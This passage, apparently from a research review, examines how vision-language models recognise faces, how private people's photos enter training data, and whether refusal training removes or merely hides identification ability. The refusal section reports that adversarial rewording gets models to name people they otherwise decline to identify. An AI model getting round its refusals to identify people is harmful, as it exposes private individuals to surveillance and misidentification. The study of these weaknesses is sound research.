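
For faces, the support for this is mixed. In Qwen3-VL-2B the margins differ clearly, at 29.7 points for invented faces and 20.1 for known ones, but in Qwen3-VL-8B they are almost equal, at 8.4 and 7.6 points. The probe also does much better on known faces than on invented ones. For Qwen3-VL-8B the gap is 18.7 points, about the same as the 18.2-point gap in the direct answers, so most of the advantage is already present in the internal vectors before the model writes anything.

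Written reasoning raised accuracy on known faces by only 1.3 points in Qwen3-VL-8B and lowered it by 17.9 points in Qwen3-VL-2B. Yet reasoning should help most with known faces, because the model can write down the names and compare them.

The known faces may also have been easier for reasons unrelated to whether the models recognized them. The image generator was probably trained on many pictures of Jackie Chan, so it may draw him more consistently than a man it has only one portrait of. The celebrities may look less alike than the invented men. Yao Ming and Jungkook, for example, differ in age and face shape, so a model could tell them apart without recognizing either.

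One check would be to compare how different models do on the same person. Jungkook is a natural test case because the 2-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL named him at least once and the 4-billion version did not. If knowing him helps, the 4-billion version should do unusually badly on his pictures compared with those of other men. But Shahgir and colleagues report only averages over all the known faces.

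### Teaching a model names for squiggles

The best evidence that names themselves help comes from a test with random squiggles. Shahgir and colleagues ran the same four-way matching task on the squiggles, and Qwen3-VL-2B scored 29.0%, barely better than guessing. They then taught the model a name for each squiggle, using tasks that never required matching shapes across two pictures. Its matching score rose to 62.8% with random strings such as "0QK2Z2", 70.2% with human names and 86.0% with ordinary words such as "anchor". After this training, the model matched the squiggles by name in its written reasoning.

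This is a proper intervention because it changed only the training and kept the shapes the same. But the training also gave the model practice with these particular squiggles, so names may not account for the whole gain. Nobody has repeated the experiment with faces.

A second experiment suggests that models struggle to match strangers partly because of their training. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-2B to match squiggles directly, using 1,000 pairs of pictures and no faces. Its accuracy rose from 41.1% to 60.4% on invented faces and from 77.1% to 89.8% on known faces. Gemma 3 4B improved less, from 32.4% to 38.8% on invented faces and from 49.8% to 60.8% on known faces. Current scores are therefore a poor guide to how well these models could match strangers after training on faces.

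### Reading names in the middle layers

The logit lens had shown Jungkook's name emerging inside Gemma 3 12B, but that was a single example. To compare known and invented faces more systematically, Shahgir and colleagues collected the top word for every patch of each face and measured how much the sets of words overlapped. For two faces with word sets $A$ and $B$ at a given layer, the Jaccard distance is

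$$D_J(A,B)=1-\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

In an invented example, the words for one face are "eye", "nose", "Korean" and "Jungkook", and the words for another are "eye", "nose", "Korean" and "Jin". The faces share three of the five distinct words, so the distance between them is 0.4. If the words for two strangers are both "eye", "nose", "Korean" and "hair", the distance is 0, and the words can't be used to distinguish them.

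Known faces had larger average distances than invented ones in both Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL-8B, from about the fourth layer on. In Gemma 3, recognizable words appear only after about layer 30, so the difference in those later layers is the most informative. This difference fits the idea that names help to distinguish known faces, but known faces could also produce more varied words because they look less alike.

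The researchers read these words from the image tokens. Such a language model usually processes its input in order, so if the picture comes before the question, the activations for the picture can't depend on the question. The name would then appear in the middle layers whether the user asked who the person was, which two faces matched, or what colour the tie was. But a readable name doesn't prove that the model uses it in its answer.

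### Asked for an age, the model recalls a person

*When a Zero-Shooter Cheats* gives evidence that models use a person's identity to estimate age. The researchers asked vision-language models to estimate a person's age from a photograph and reply with a single number. The prompt didn't mention identity. For a picture of the actor Will Smith at 32, Gemma 3 answered 50, close to his age when the model's training data ended. It still answered 50 after the researchers added heavy noise to the picture. For a person it didn't recognize, noise changed the answer from 25 to 60.

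The researchers call this the identity shortcut. The model recognizes the person and reports an age it associates with them instead of judging the face in the picture.

Measuring the effect directly would require two copies of a model that differ only in whether they know the person. The researchers used a substitute called MiVOLO, a specialized age estimator whose training pictures probably included few celebrities and which learned no names. They measured how far each vision-language model's estimates were from MiVOLO's, first on photographs of celebrities the model had correctly identified and then on a comparison set. With $f$ for the vision-language model, $g$ for MiVOLO, $K$ for the identified photographs and $U$ for the comparison set, the estimated effect is

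$$\delta=\mathbb{E}_{x\in K}\,|f(x)-g(x)|-\mathbb{E}_{x\in U}\,|f(x)-g(x)|$$

The second term removes the ordinary disagreement between two age estimators. All the figures below are in years.

| Model | Gap from MiVOLO, identified celebrities | Gap from MiVOLO, comparison set | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4.48 | 3.03 | 1.45 |
| Gemma 3 | 5.55 | 4.39 | 1.16 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 4.57 | 4.16 | 0.41 |
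| Gemma 4 | 3.32 | 3.05 | 0.27 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 3.71 | 3.46 | 0.25 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 7.82 | 7.89 | −0.07 |

Only the effects for Gemini 3 Flash and Gemma 3 are clearly larger than the stated uncertainties. An average of 1.45 years could come from large errors in a few pictures. An 18-year error like the one about Will Smith, in 8% of the photographs, would be enough to produce it.

The true effects could well be larger. The comparison set was a random sample from CelebA, which contains only celebrities, so the models probably knew some of those people too. That would raise the second term and make the difference smaller.

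The researchers explain Qwen 3.5's result similarly. They think it uses the shortcut for every CelebA picture, even when it misidentifies the person, so both terms contain the same error, which cancels out. Consistent with this, Qwen 3.5's estimates differed from MiVOLO's more than any other model's did on both sets. Qwen 3.5 could also just be bad at estimating ages, but suppressing the shortcut later improved its estimates considerably, which favours the researchers' explanation.

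Identified celebrities are probably more famous than those in the comparison set, so their pictures may show more make-up, retouching and professional lighting, any of which could make two age estimators disagree. The models may also have recognized a well-known photograph rather than the face, as Bao and colleagues found when models named people whose faces were no longer in the picture. The matching experiment avoids that problem because its pictures were newly generated.

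### Suppressing the shortcut

Telling the models to ignore who the person was, or to concentrate on visual appearance, made no noticeable difference. The researchers therefore changed the models' activations directly. They recorded the activations at the last token of the prompt, in the first half of the model's layers, and averaged them separately for people the model knew and people it didn't. They then moved the activations for each new picture from the "known" average towards the "unknown" one:

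$$t'=t+\alpha\,(t_{\text{unknown}}-t_{\text{known}})$$

Here $t$ stands for the original activations, and $\alpha$, which controls the strength of the push, was 3. This method, called activation steering, leaves the model's weights unchanged. It requires access to the activations, so the researchers couldn't try it on Gemini 3 Flash.

Five open models estimated ages on AgeDB, which shows celebrities, and FG-Net, which shows 82 people who aren't celebrities. Steering reduced the average error by 10.8% across the ten combinations of model and dataset. On AgeDB, Qwen 3.5's average error fell from 13.5 to 10.7 years, while Gemma 4's rose slightly, from 6.5 to 6.7. The improvements on AgeDB were larger for people the models had correctly identified, as expected if steering suppresses recall.

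The largest improvement was on the ordinary people in FG-Net, where Gemma 3's average error fell by 25.4%, from 8.4 to 6.2 years. The researchers suspect that models mistake some strangers for celebrities and report the celebrity's age instead. The errors of Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 on FG-Net formed two clusters, as they would if the models handled some faces differently from others, while MiVOLO's formed one.

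To estimate how often this happens, the researchers counted pictures of strangers that produced activations resembling those for known people. For FG-Net, the share was about 1% in both Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4. For faces from drone videos uploaded after the models' training data ended, it was 17.7% in Qwen 3.5 and 10.9% in Gemma 4. A face recognition operator would call these false positives, although the models never reported a match or gave a name.

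But this measure doesn't explain why Gemma 3 improved more than any other model, since it flagged none of the FG-Net pictures for Gemma 3. It flagged only 0.6% of them for Qwen2.5-VL, which improved by 22%. Either the measure misses most mistaken identities, or steering improves age estimates in some other way, such as by correcting a general tendency to guess too high or too low. The evidence that models mistake strangers for celebrities is therefore much weaker than the evidence that they recall the ages of celebrities they recognize.

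### Recognition that nobody asked for

The age experiment shows that identifying a person can affect a model's answer even when the user sees only a number and no name. The researchers expect the same for estimates of sex, height and weight, but they tested only age. They point out that platforms already use automated age estimation to comply with EU and Australian rules on minors' access, so a wrong identification could affect someone who never asked to be identified.

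Models don't draw on their information about people in every task, though. GPT-5.6 rarely detected the famous people whom Bao and colleagues had inserted into historical scenes. It did much better with out-of-place objects, such as a jet airliner in a picture from 1900, and identified the object or the contradiction in 54.8% of those cases. The task was to judge whether the picture was authentic, and a familiar face may be less useful for that than for guessing an age.

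Testers might be able to use age questions to check whether an assistant that refuses to name people still recognizes them. They could show it old photographs of a public figure and see whether its estimates are close to the person's current age. One photograph would be weak evidence, because ordinary estimates are often wrong by several years. Dozens from different decades would be more convincing, particularly if the estimates barely changed as the person aged.

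It is unknown whether a model would respond the same way to a private individual it had memorized, because every known face in these experiments belonged to a public figure. To find out, researchers could teach a model the names and birth years of half of a group of volunteers, much as Wen and colleagues taught Gemma 3 the names of invented people, and then ask it how old each volunteer is in old photographs. Choosing the half at random would prevent differences in fame, make-up or lighting from explaining the result.

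## Private individuals: what dataset audits and tests show

To test whether a model can name a private individual, a researcher needs photographs of that person and their correct name. Publishing such a test set would mean publishing named photographs of private people, so researchers have mostly avoided making one. Hintersdorf and colleagues used only actors for this reason. The standard face datasets are little help because VGGFace2 and CelebA contain celebrities, while Flickr-Faces-HQ, which shows many ordinary people, has no names.

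The evidence about private individuals is mostly indirect. Audits of training data show whose names and faces a model could have learned, and a few small tests include people who aren't famous.

### Ordinary people in the training data

CommonPool is DataComp's collection of 12.8 billion image-text pairs. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* examines a random 0.1% sample, downloaded in April 2025, for personal information. The researchers kept the images on a secure server and changed details in the published examples so that readers could not trace anyone.

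To check how many faces the automatic blurring had missed, the researchers first ran a second face detector, Amazon's Rekognition, on 100,000 random pictures. It detected faces in 1,445 pictures where DataComp's own detector had found none. The researchers checked all 1,445 and confirmed human faces in 854, while the others were drawings or false alarms. They estimate that the default download of the whole collection leaves human faces unblurred in 100 to 119 million pictures. The true number is probably higher, because both detectors can miss the same face and the estimate excludes pictures in which DataComp's detector found some faces but not others.

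Most of the missed faces covered less than 400 square pixels (about 20 by 20), which makes them hard to identify. Only 52 of the 854 pictures also had a name in the caption or the image, and these 52 matter most here. At the same rate, the full collection would contain about 6.7 million such pictures, though some show celebrities and the name isn't always that of the person pictured.

The researchers also found 142 pairs that gave someone's full name along with their religion, ethnicity or sexual orientation. Of these, 139 showed a face, and the detector had missed 20 of those. One caption named a high school student at a queer event. The student had given the photograph to a news site for an interview and presumably did not expect it to end up in training data.

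Other pictures showed passports, driver's licences, credit cards and birth certificates. The researchers found 168 résumés whose owners they could match to an online profile, which suggests that the full collection contains between 136,000 and 200,000 such résumés. Many showed a photograph alongside the name, but the name is part of the image and may not be in the caption. Training an encoder like CLIP on a résumé captioned "graphic designer CV" would do little to link the name to the face.

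Human Rights Watch (2024) searched LAION-5B for photographs of Brazilian children, and then of Australian children. Human Rights Watch's *Australia* (2024) describes a photograph of two boys, aged three and four, in front of a mural. The caption gives their full names, ages and the name of their preschool in Perth. This information did not appear to exist anywhere else on the internet. Other photographs came from personal blogs, schools and an unlisted YouTube video, and many apparently could not be found through an online search.

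The group found 190 photographs of Australian children after reviewing fewer than 0.0001% of the 5.85 billion pairs (about 5,850). It considers this a large undercount. It did not present the pairs it reviewed as a random sample, so the figure can't be scaled up as the CommonPool estimates can.

LAION, the German non-profit that manages the dataset, confirmed the findings. Human Rights Watch's *720 Australian and Brazilian Children Better Protected from AI Misuse* (2024) reports that by September 2024, LAION's newly released dataset no longer contained the identified photographs of 362 Australian and 358 Brazilian children. LAION disputed that models trained on LAION-5B could reproduce personal data verbatim. That dispute is mainly about image generators copying their training pictures, which is a different problem from a model naming a face in a new photograph. Human Rights Watch also points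 out that it could do this research only because the dataset is open, and that nobody outside the companies can examine private datasets.

### Why being in the data is not enough

A photo in a dataset may never be used to train a model. CommonPool is a list of links, and 21.4% of those in the audited sample no longer worked in April 2025, so developers who download it in different years train on photos of somewhat different people. Developers also filter such collections before training.

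If the photograph does reach the model, the model can link the face to a name only if the caption includes the name and enough of the face is visible. Blurring makes a link less likely but doesn't rule it out, since encoders trained on DataComp's blurred faces could still name some celebrities.

Training then has to pair the face and the name often enough for the model to link them. Even the 24.9% success rate for people with one photograph, in Hintersdorf and colleagues' experiments, took 50 passes through a small dataset. The boys in Perth apparently had one caption among 5.85 billion. That caption also contains two names, and without another picture of either boy, a model may have no way to learn which name belongs to which face. A model is very unlikely to be able to name either of them from a new photograph.

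People with a few dozen captioned photographs are a more realistic concern. A local councillor, an academic or an amateur athlete could easily have that many. The identity inference test, in which the tester supplies the name, recognized about three in five rare celebrities with 25 to 50 captions, so it would probably work for many councillors too.

### Tests along a scale of fame

*PII-VisBench* (Shahariar, Al Nazi et al., 2026) compares how models respond to questions about people with different amounts of online coverage. It uses 200 faces, 50 at each of four levels of visibility. The high level consists of globally known people, and the medium level includes regional celebrities and academics. The low level consists of real people whose photographs had few or no matches in a reverse image search, and the zero level consists of generated faces of people who don't exist.

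Researchers asked 18 open models 20 questions about each face, including the person's name, age, home address and social security number. Another model classified each reply as a refusal or an answer, and checked whether the answers contained personal information. The researchers also checked 100 questions per level by hand, 53 about names and 47 about birth dates.

| Visibility | Disclosure rate | Refusal rate | Correct answers out of 100 |
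|---|---|---|---|
| High | 9.10% | 60.6% | 7 |
| Medium | 8.86% | 62.4% | 2 |
| Low | 5.34% | 69.0% | 0 |
| Zero (generated faces) | 6.46% | 66.4% | 0 |

A disclosure here is a reply that contains what looks like personal information, whether or not it is true. LLaVA-1.5 7B had a disclosure rate of about 26% at every level, including for generated faces, where there was no real person to disclose anything about. The 13-billion-parameter version gave a specific street address for a generated face.

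The hand check is closer to a test of memory, but it can't show whether models know private individuals. Shahariar and colleagues checked the answers by searching the web with the photograph, and had selected the low-visibility people because such searches found little or nothing. Even if a model had correctly named one of these people, the researchers probably couldn't have confirmed it, so finding no correct names in this group was close to inevitable. For high-visibility people, 5 of the 53 answers about names were correct, compared with 2 of 53 for medium-visibility people, a difference too small to be sure of.

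The fall in the disclosure rate from 9.10% to 5.34% also partly reflects refusals. Shahariar and colleagues define the rate as the share of non-refusal replies that contain a disclosure, but the published numbers look like shares of all replies. For medium-visibility people, for example, Qwen2.5 7B answered only about 150 of 1,000 questions, so a single disclosure would give a rate of about 0.7%, but the published rate is 0.10%, or one in 1,000. Dividing the published averages by the share of questions answered gives about 28% for high-visibility people and 22% for low-visibility people. On these corrected figures, about half of the fall comes from the higher refusal rate.

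Some of those refusals may mean that the model didn't recognize the person. One of the three methods for counting refusals was to search for phrases such as "I am unable", which a model might also use when it has no answer.

The July 2025 test of six assistants included one named person who isn't famous, the developer who ran it. The developer had used the same portrait on social media since 2018, and it appears in a Google image search for their name. This makes it a good picture for testing whether models learned to name ordinary people from web training.

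None of the six models gave the developer's name. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen 2.5-VL replied that the picture showed nobody notable. GPT-4.1 refused, and Claude Sonnet 4 described the person's jacket. Mistral Small 3.2 wrote that it couldn't identify people in images, although it had named Barack Obama in another image.

The prompt asked only for notable people, so a model could have recognized the developer and still left out the name. Given a different prompt, GPT-4.1 named Obama but answered that it didn't know who the developer was. This is slightly better evidence, but it covers only one model and one person.

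For a stronger test, researchers could recruit volunteers with different amounts of online coverage and count the captions that name each of them in a public dataset such as LAION-2B. They could then take new photographs of the volunteers and try to recover their names from an encoder trained on that dataset. The volunteers' consent would remove the main ethical obstacle, and the new photographs would prevent the encoder from succeeding by recognizing an old picture.

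### Thirty-five right names and 250 wrong ones

Even a model that has memorized some private individuals could be a poor tool for identifying strangers. Suppose someone photographs 100,000 strangers, 100 of whom the model has memorized. It names 35 of those 100 correctly and gives no name for the other 65. It also gives a wrong name to 0.25% of the remaining 99,900, which is about 250 people. Only 35 of the roughly 285 names are right, a precision of about 12%.

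These rates are assumptions, but 35% is high for a single photograph. The best encoder in Webster and Furon's audit named about a third of public figures at the strictest setting, and only when it used all the available photographs of each person.

With $\pi$ for the share of people the model knows, $r$ for the share of those it names correctly, and $w$ for the share of unknown people it gives a wrong name, the precision is

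$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi r}{\pi r+(1-\pi)w}$$

The table keeps $r$ at 35% and $w$ at 0.25% and changes only the number of people the model knows.

| People known, out of 100,000 | Right names | Wrong names | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 or 4 | 250 | 1% |
| 100 | 35 | 250 | 12% |
| 1,000 | 350 | 248 | 59% |
| 10,000 | 3,500 | 225 | 94% |

The same model could therefore be quite reliable at a film premiere but nearly useless on a street. To reach 90% precision on the street with 100 known people, it could misname only about one in 26,000 unknown people.

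A wrong name can harm the person it belongs to. If a shopkeeper uses a model to identify a suspected thief from a security camera, and the model names someone who lives nearby, the shopkeeper may report that person to the police or accuse them online. The name will probably suit the suspect's face, and true facts about the wrong person, such as an employer, would make the answer more convincing. Most people would notice if a model mistook a stranger for Barack Obama, but few could spot the mistake if the name belonged to a private individual.

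### Systems built to identify strangers

To identify a stranger, people can already use systems that don't depend on a model's memory. Clearview AI scraped billions of photographs from the public web, including Facebook, Instagram and LinkedIn. Given a photograph of a random person on the street, its app returns the places online where it has found that face, according to a reporter's account in Live Science. The headline figure in Vlačihová's *60 miliard tváří*, a Czech article on face search companies, is 60 billion faces.

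A gallery like Clearview's needs only one photograph of a person to find a match. It also returns the web pages where the photograph appeared, so a user can check whether the match is right, whereas a name from a model's memory comes without a source.

A face search engine can find a photograph in its gallery even if the photograph has no caption. In GZERO Media's *Your face is all over the internet*, a journalist describes trying PimEyes, a face search service open to the public. In less than a minute, the $30 version found a picture of the journalist at a press conference, although the picture had not been labelled with a name. A multimodal model could not have learned the journalist's name from that picture, but someone using a face search engine may find the name on another page in the results.

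Clearview is also testing an AI agent called InquiryIQ, which starts from a possible match and searches the web for more about the person. Lacsina reported in *This AI can search the web and piece together your life* (September 2026) that the agent looks for aliases, employers, addresses, social media accounts and associates. Clearview says InquiryIQ is a prototype that the company has not released to the police, and that a human would have to verify the results. If the original match is wrong, the agent could collect a lot of accurate information about the wrong person, and an investigator would have to notice the error despite a convincing profile.

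Meta has explored face recognition for its smart glasses. *Meta Removes Face-Recognition System From Its Smart Glasses, Is Mad About it* (Dellinger, 2026) recounts that WIRED found code for a feature called NameTag in the Meta AI app, which had been downloaded onto more than 50 million devices. The feature would reportedly have told wearers the identity of people it recognized. It was never active, and Meta reportedly removed the code on June 5, 2026, the day after WIRED's report. A Meta spokesperson said the company had made no final decision.

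A company with named profile pictures could build a feature like NameTag by enrolling them in a conventional face recognition gallery, without needing a multimodal model that remembers faces.

### Linking clues about one person

A multimodal model can also help identify someone it has never learned about, by connecting information from several sources. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *MultiPriv* with 40 invented people. For each person, they made ten images and a written description, with details such as a face, a name, fingerprints, an address and travel information.

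The benchmark has nine tasks in English and Chinese. Four test whether a model can find and read personal information, and five test whether it can link that information to a person. In one linking task, the model decides whether different images belong to the same person. In another, it follows a chain of clues, for example from a face to a location and then to an identity.

Sun and colleagues tested over 50 models, but ran the linking tasks on only some of them. Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking had the highest overall linking score, 87%, and the 4-billion-parameter version scored almost the same. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83% and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 81%. GPT-5 scored only 46%, but it refused 45% of the questions and answered 91% of the rest correctly.

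The people were invented, so the models could not have known them from training. The high scores show that a model can assemble a profile of someone it hasn't memorized if it is given the clues. Real clues would be messier and harder to find. Sun and colleagues did not test searches of outside databases or agents that collect their own information, which is what InquiryIQ is meant to do.

A model's memory could give such an agent a name to start from when the photograph contains no badge, logo or other clue and the user has no access to a face gallery. The name wouldn't have to be reliable if the agent could check it. In the example with 100,000 strangers, suppose the agent finds photographs of people with each of the 285 names and compares them with the original picture. If this check keeps 90% of the right names and 1% of the wrong ones, about 31 or 32 right names and 2 or 3 wrong ones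 remain, which raises the precision from 12% to about 93%.

Low precision therefore gives people little protection once a model can search the web and compare faces. Low coverage still protects most of them, because checking the model's guesses can't add a name it didn't produce. In this example, the agent would correctly identify about 3 in 10,000 strangers, while a gallery could in principle find anyone whose face is in it.

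## Refusal training: is the ability removed or hidden?

Some chat assistants decline to name anyone from a photograph because their developers trained them to refuse. That training may have erased the link between the face and the name, or it may have only stopped the model from writing the name. In the second case, the model could still name the person if the developer relaxes its policy or somebody else gains control of the model.

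### Company policies and published refusal rates

OpenAI first allowed its model to name public figures and then stopped. In July 2023, while selected users were testing GPT-4's image input, OpenAI researcher Sandhini Agarwal said that the model could identify public figures, such as people with a Wikipedia page, according to Biometric Update's *ChatGPT facial recognition potential makes OpenAI nervous*. By September, when OpenAI announced the model's general release as GPT-4V, OpenAI no longer allowed this. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), a report on the model's safety tests, lists requests that the model refused, including naming a person, judging whether two pictures showed the same person, and stating someone's age or race. OpenAI left open whether future models should identify public figures such as Alan Turing.

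The company tested these refusals on photographs of celebrities and politicians, and used its own employees to represent semi-private and private individuals. GPT-4V refused more than 98% of the requests, and its accuracy at identifying people fell to 0%.

OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (April 2025) gives separate rates for plain requests and for adversarial requests, which testers write to get around a refusal.

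| Model | Plain requests refused | Adversarial requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 100% | 95% |
| o4-mini | 100% | 88% |
| o1 | 100% | 77% |

These rates may not apply to OpenAI's current models. The image tests in OpenAI's August system card, *GPT-5.6* (2026), cover hate, extremism, self-harm and erotic content, but not identification. The vision section of its September card, *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), doesn't mention identification either.

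OpenAI also has rules for users. Its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, prohibit "facial recognition databases without data subject consent" and real-time remote biometric identification in public spaces. They also have a general ban on compromising other people's privacy, but no exception for public figures and no specific rule about asking who is in a single photograph.

For the other companies, the best evidence is how their models behave. The developer Max Woolf, who writes as minimaxir, tested six assistants in July 2025. He quotes a heading in Anthropic's usage policy against compromising "someone's privacy or identity", but says that naming public figures arguably doesn't break that rule. Claude Sonnet 4 still declined to name them. It used context to recognize the *Fantastic Four* poster as an advertisement for the film, but said it could not identify the actors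 "based on their appearance alone". Woolf found nothing specific to privacy in Anthropic's standing instructions for Claude in its app, which suggests that the refusals came from training.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Meta's Llama 4 Scout named public figures in the same test, but *WorldVQA* left out scores for Gemini and xAI's Grok on questions about people because those models refused too often. A few test results can't show what rule a company has set, and the 2025 results may not hold for its models in late 2026.

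### What each hypothesis predicts

In refusal training, developers pair requests with the replies they want and adjust the model's weights until it gives those replies to similar requests. For example, OpenAI wanted the model to answer a question about the personality of someone in a photograph with "I'm sorry, I can't help with that." If the model learns to start this way when a user asks for a name, it stops before writing one. The training therefore doesn't directly target the link between the face and the name, although it could weaken that link as a side effect.

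Let $a$ be the share of requests that a model answers and $k$ the share of those answers that give the right name. The share of all requests that produce the right name is then

$$N=a\,k$$

Refusal training lowers $a$. If a model refuses every request, $N$ is zero whether the model could have named everyone or no one. A refusal rate is $1-a$, so it contains no information about $k$.

If training has removed the ability, the model should treat a film star and a stranger alike in every task. It should be no better at matching the film star's photographs than the stranger's, and it should judge both people's ages only from how they look. Its internal activations should not distinguish known people from unknown ones, and any name it gives should be no more accurate than a guess.

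If training has only hidden the ability, the model should still process known faces differently from unfamiliar ones. A film star's name might be readable in the middle layers, or the model might respond to an old photograph with the star's current age instead of the age shown. It might also give the name when a user words the request differently.

Testing a single model can't always settle the question. If the model treats a famous face like a stranger's, it may never have learned that face. If it treats the two differently, the reason could be the retouching and lighting in celebrity portraits. The best test would compare the same model before and after refusal training, using new photographs of the same people. Developers could do this with any of their models, and outsiders could when a developer publishes both versions. Testing closed models from outside is harder, partly because OpenAI's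 usage policies prohibit unsolicited safety testing.

A model has to recognize public figures to follow a policy that makes an exception for them. For example, it must recognize Alan Turing to name him while declining to name his neighbour. A blanket refusal doesn't require recognition, because the model can refuse based on the request alone.

### Evidence that the names are still there

GPT-4V's accuracy was probably 0% because it refused to answer, not because it had lost the ability to recognize faces. OpenAI's test asked the model to choose from five options, so a model that recognized nobody and guessed would have scored about 20%. OpenAI also wrote that it had steered the accuracy to 0%, and two months earlier one of its researchers had said that the model could identify public figures.

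GPT-4o provides stronger evidence that the ability is hidden. It often refused questions in *FaceXBench*, but it suggested the right name for about half of the public figures in Webster and Furon's audit, which it could not have done if refusal training had erased the links between faces and names. Other models that declined to name public figures have also named the same people correctly when testers changed the instructions.

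OpenAI's o1 refused every plain request but only 77% of the adversarial ones, so the wording clearly affected whether it answered. But OpenAI doesn't report how many of the other replies contained the right name, and some may have been wrong guesses, so the tests don't show how often the model could still identify people.

The wording of a refusal might reveal that the model recognized the person. GPT-4.1 refused the requests about all four of Woolf's pictures when first asked. For the three pictures of famous people, it replied that it couldn't help with that. For the picture of Woolf, who isn't famous, it replied that it couldn't identify this person. The model may have recognized the famous people and treated those requests differently. But if it had picked between the two wordings at random, Woolf's picture would have been the only one with a different reply up to one time in eight. Hundreds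 of pictures, with several replies to each, would make a much better test.

The names researchers read in the middle layers of Gemma 3 and the age estimates that followed a celebrity's identity both came from models that did not refuse to name people. Researchers can look for the same traces in a model that refuses, but these results don't establish that it has them.

The evidence strongly suggests that refusal training hides the ability to identify public figures rather than removing it, at least in the GPT models tested. The question remains open for private individuals. OpenAI tested whether GPT-4V would refuse to name OpenAI employees, but doesn't report whether the model could name any of them before refusal training.

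### Refusal rates depend on the model, the question and the judge

Refusal rates vary widely between models. In *PII-VisBench*, Shahariar and colleagues tested 18 open models on people of varying fame. The InternVL3 models, Phi3.5 and Llama 3.2 refused roughly 85% to 97% of questions about personal information, while the LLaVA-1.5 models and Qwen2 refused only about 30% to 43%.

Newer models did not always refuse more often. For globally known people, the refusal rate rose from 31.6% in Qwen2 7B to 61.3% in Qwen3 8B, but fell from about 90% to 80% between InternVL 3 and 3.5. Refusal rates did not consistently rise or fall with model size either. The Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters refused about 51% of questions, compared with 71% for the 8-billion model and 58% for the 32-billion model.

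Refusal rates varied even more with the type of information requested. On average, the models refused 90% of questions about social security numbers but only 40% of those about race and 14% of those about sex. Rewording the questions mostly preserved the ranking of the models, but it lowered the refusal rates of some, particularly the small SmolVLM models, by about 5 to 15 percentage points. This effect of phrasing is easier to explain if the models learned to refuse certain requests than if they lost the knowledge.

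When asked for the person's name, the models refused 47% of the time for globally known people and 76% of the time for people with almost no online presence. This difference probably reflects recognition, but we can learn little about refusal training from it, because the refusal counts include replies such as "I am unable to identify this person". A model with no privacy training would produce the same pattern if it named the people it knew and gave that reply for everyone else.

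The measured refusal rate also depended heavily on the counting method. For Qwen2.5 7B's replies about globally known people, a search for typical refusal phrases found 57% refusals. GPT-4.1-mini, acting as a judge, counted 28%, and another model, Qwen3Guard, counted 82%. The published figure of 56% is the average of the three. A small difference between two models' refusal rates may therefore be due more to the counting method than to the models' behavior.

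### Cleaning the training data

Instead of adding refusals to a finished model, developers can remove personal details from the data it learns from. *Safe-LLaVA* (2026) tries this with the data used to train the open LLaVA models, but for physical attributes rather than names. The researchers asked GPT-4o to look for mentions of age, sex, race, eye colour and weight in the questions and answers, and to apply one of three rules:

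- If the question asked about such an attribute, GPT-4o replaced the answer with a refusal.
- If only the answer mentioned one, GPT-4o made it more general. For example, "A young Asian man is reading a book" became "A person is reading a book."
- If neither did, GPT-4o left the answer alone.

They then trained a new model, Safe-LLaVA, on the cleaned data, with the same design and settings as LLaVA-1.5 7B. They report that it was better at refusing direct questions and at avoiding leaks, meaning attributes that a model mentions without being asked. In their examples, Safe-LLaVA declines questions about a person's attributes and omits them from general descriptions, while LLaVA-1.5 includes them. The two models performed about equally well on benchmarks without people. Safe-LLaVA scored 86.1 on one and 56.4 on another, against 86.6 and 55.1 for LLaVA-1.5.

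The cleaning worked well but missed some examples. In a manual check of 500 random examples, 146 had originally contained sensitive details, and GPT-4o had fixed 132 of them. If the same rates hold for all 624,610 examples in the corpus, about 17,500 still contain sensitive details. GPT-4o also flagged 28 examples that contained nothing sensitive.

PRISM, the same project's benchmark, shows why the researchers didn't want to rely on refusals alone. It tests models with both direct questions about the five attributes and requests for open-ended descriptions. The leak scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better.

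| Model | Direct questions refused (two sets) | Leak protection, average over attributes | Leak protection, whole description |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% and 100% | 80.1 | 36.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.4% and 8.6% | 57.2 | 4.8 |

GPT-4o refused every direct question about these attributes, but nearly two thirds of its descriptions revealed at least one of them, if the last column gives the share of descriptions that reveal none, as its label suggests. The ability therefore seems to be hidden rather than removed, although a model can see someone's apparent age or sex in the picture without having memorized anything about them.

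Simply telling a model to protect privacy made little difference. The researchers instructed four open models not to reveal biometric information and then asked 250 questions. LLaVA-1.5 refused at most 7% on average. The measured refusal rate again depended on which model judged the replies. In one set of questions about weight, GPT counted about 2% of Qwen2.5-VL's replies as refusals, while Gemini counted 96%.

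None of this tests whether a model can name people. *PrivMark* (2026), which builds a new benchmark on PRISM, covers the same five attributes and doesn't test names either.

Training on Safe-LLaVA probably wouldn't remove a model's ability to name people. Only the data used to connect the image encoder to the language model and train the combined system to answer questions is cleaned. LLaVA-1.5 could name celebrities in the experiment by Caldarella and colleagues even though this data contained no names, so cleaning it more thoroughly should leave that ability largely intact. To prevent a model from learning to link faces with names, a developer would have to clean the much larger datasets used earlier in training, as the makers of DataComp tried to do by blurring faces.

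The cleaned data also includes refusals, so the new model's refusals don't show that it can't judge someone's age. Researchers could test this ability by giving the model tasks that depend on age without mentioning it, or by checking whether a simple classifier can still predict age from its activations.

### What refusals prevent

A hidden ability can still be hard to use. Most people who want to identify someone in a photograph will simply ask, and all three OpenAI models in the April 2025 tests refused every plain request. Someone curious about a stranger on a train may well give up after being refused.

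A refusal also prevents wrong names. If the ability were removed instead, the model could still guess, as InternVL3.5-14B did with most of the celebrities it didn't recognize. Biometric Update reported in 2023 that OpenAI was worried about invented names.

Refusals work better when the provider controls access to the model and can monitor its use. Suppose someone sends o3 adversarial requests about 1,000 photographs, and it refuses 95% of them, as in OpenAI's tests. The person gets about 50 replies, some of which may contain wrong names, and OpenAI has a record of about 950 refused requests from one account. OpenAI would have to look for this pattern, but it is much easier to notice than a single request. OpenAI's usage policies allow it to withdraw access from people who try to get around its safeguards.

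### Why refusals protect less when the weights are public

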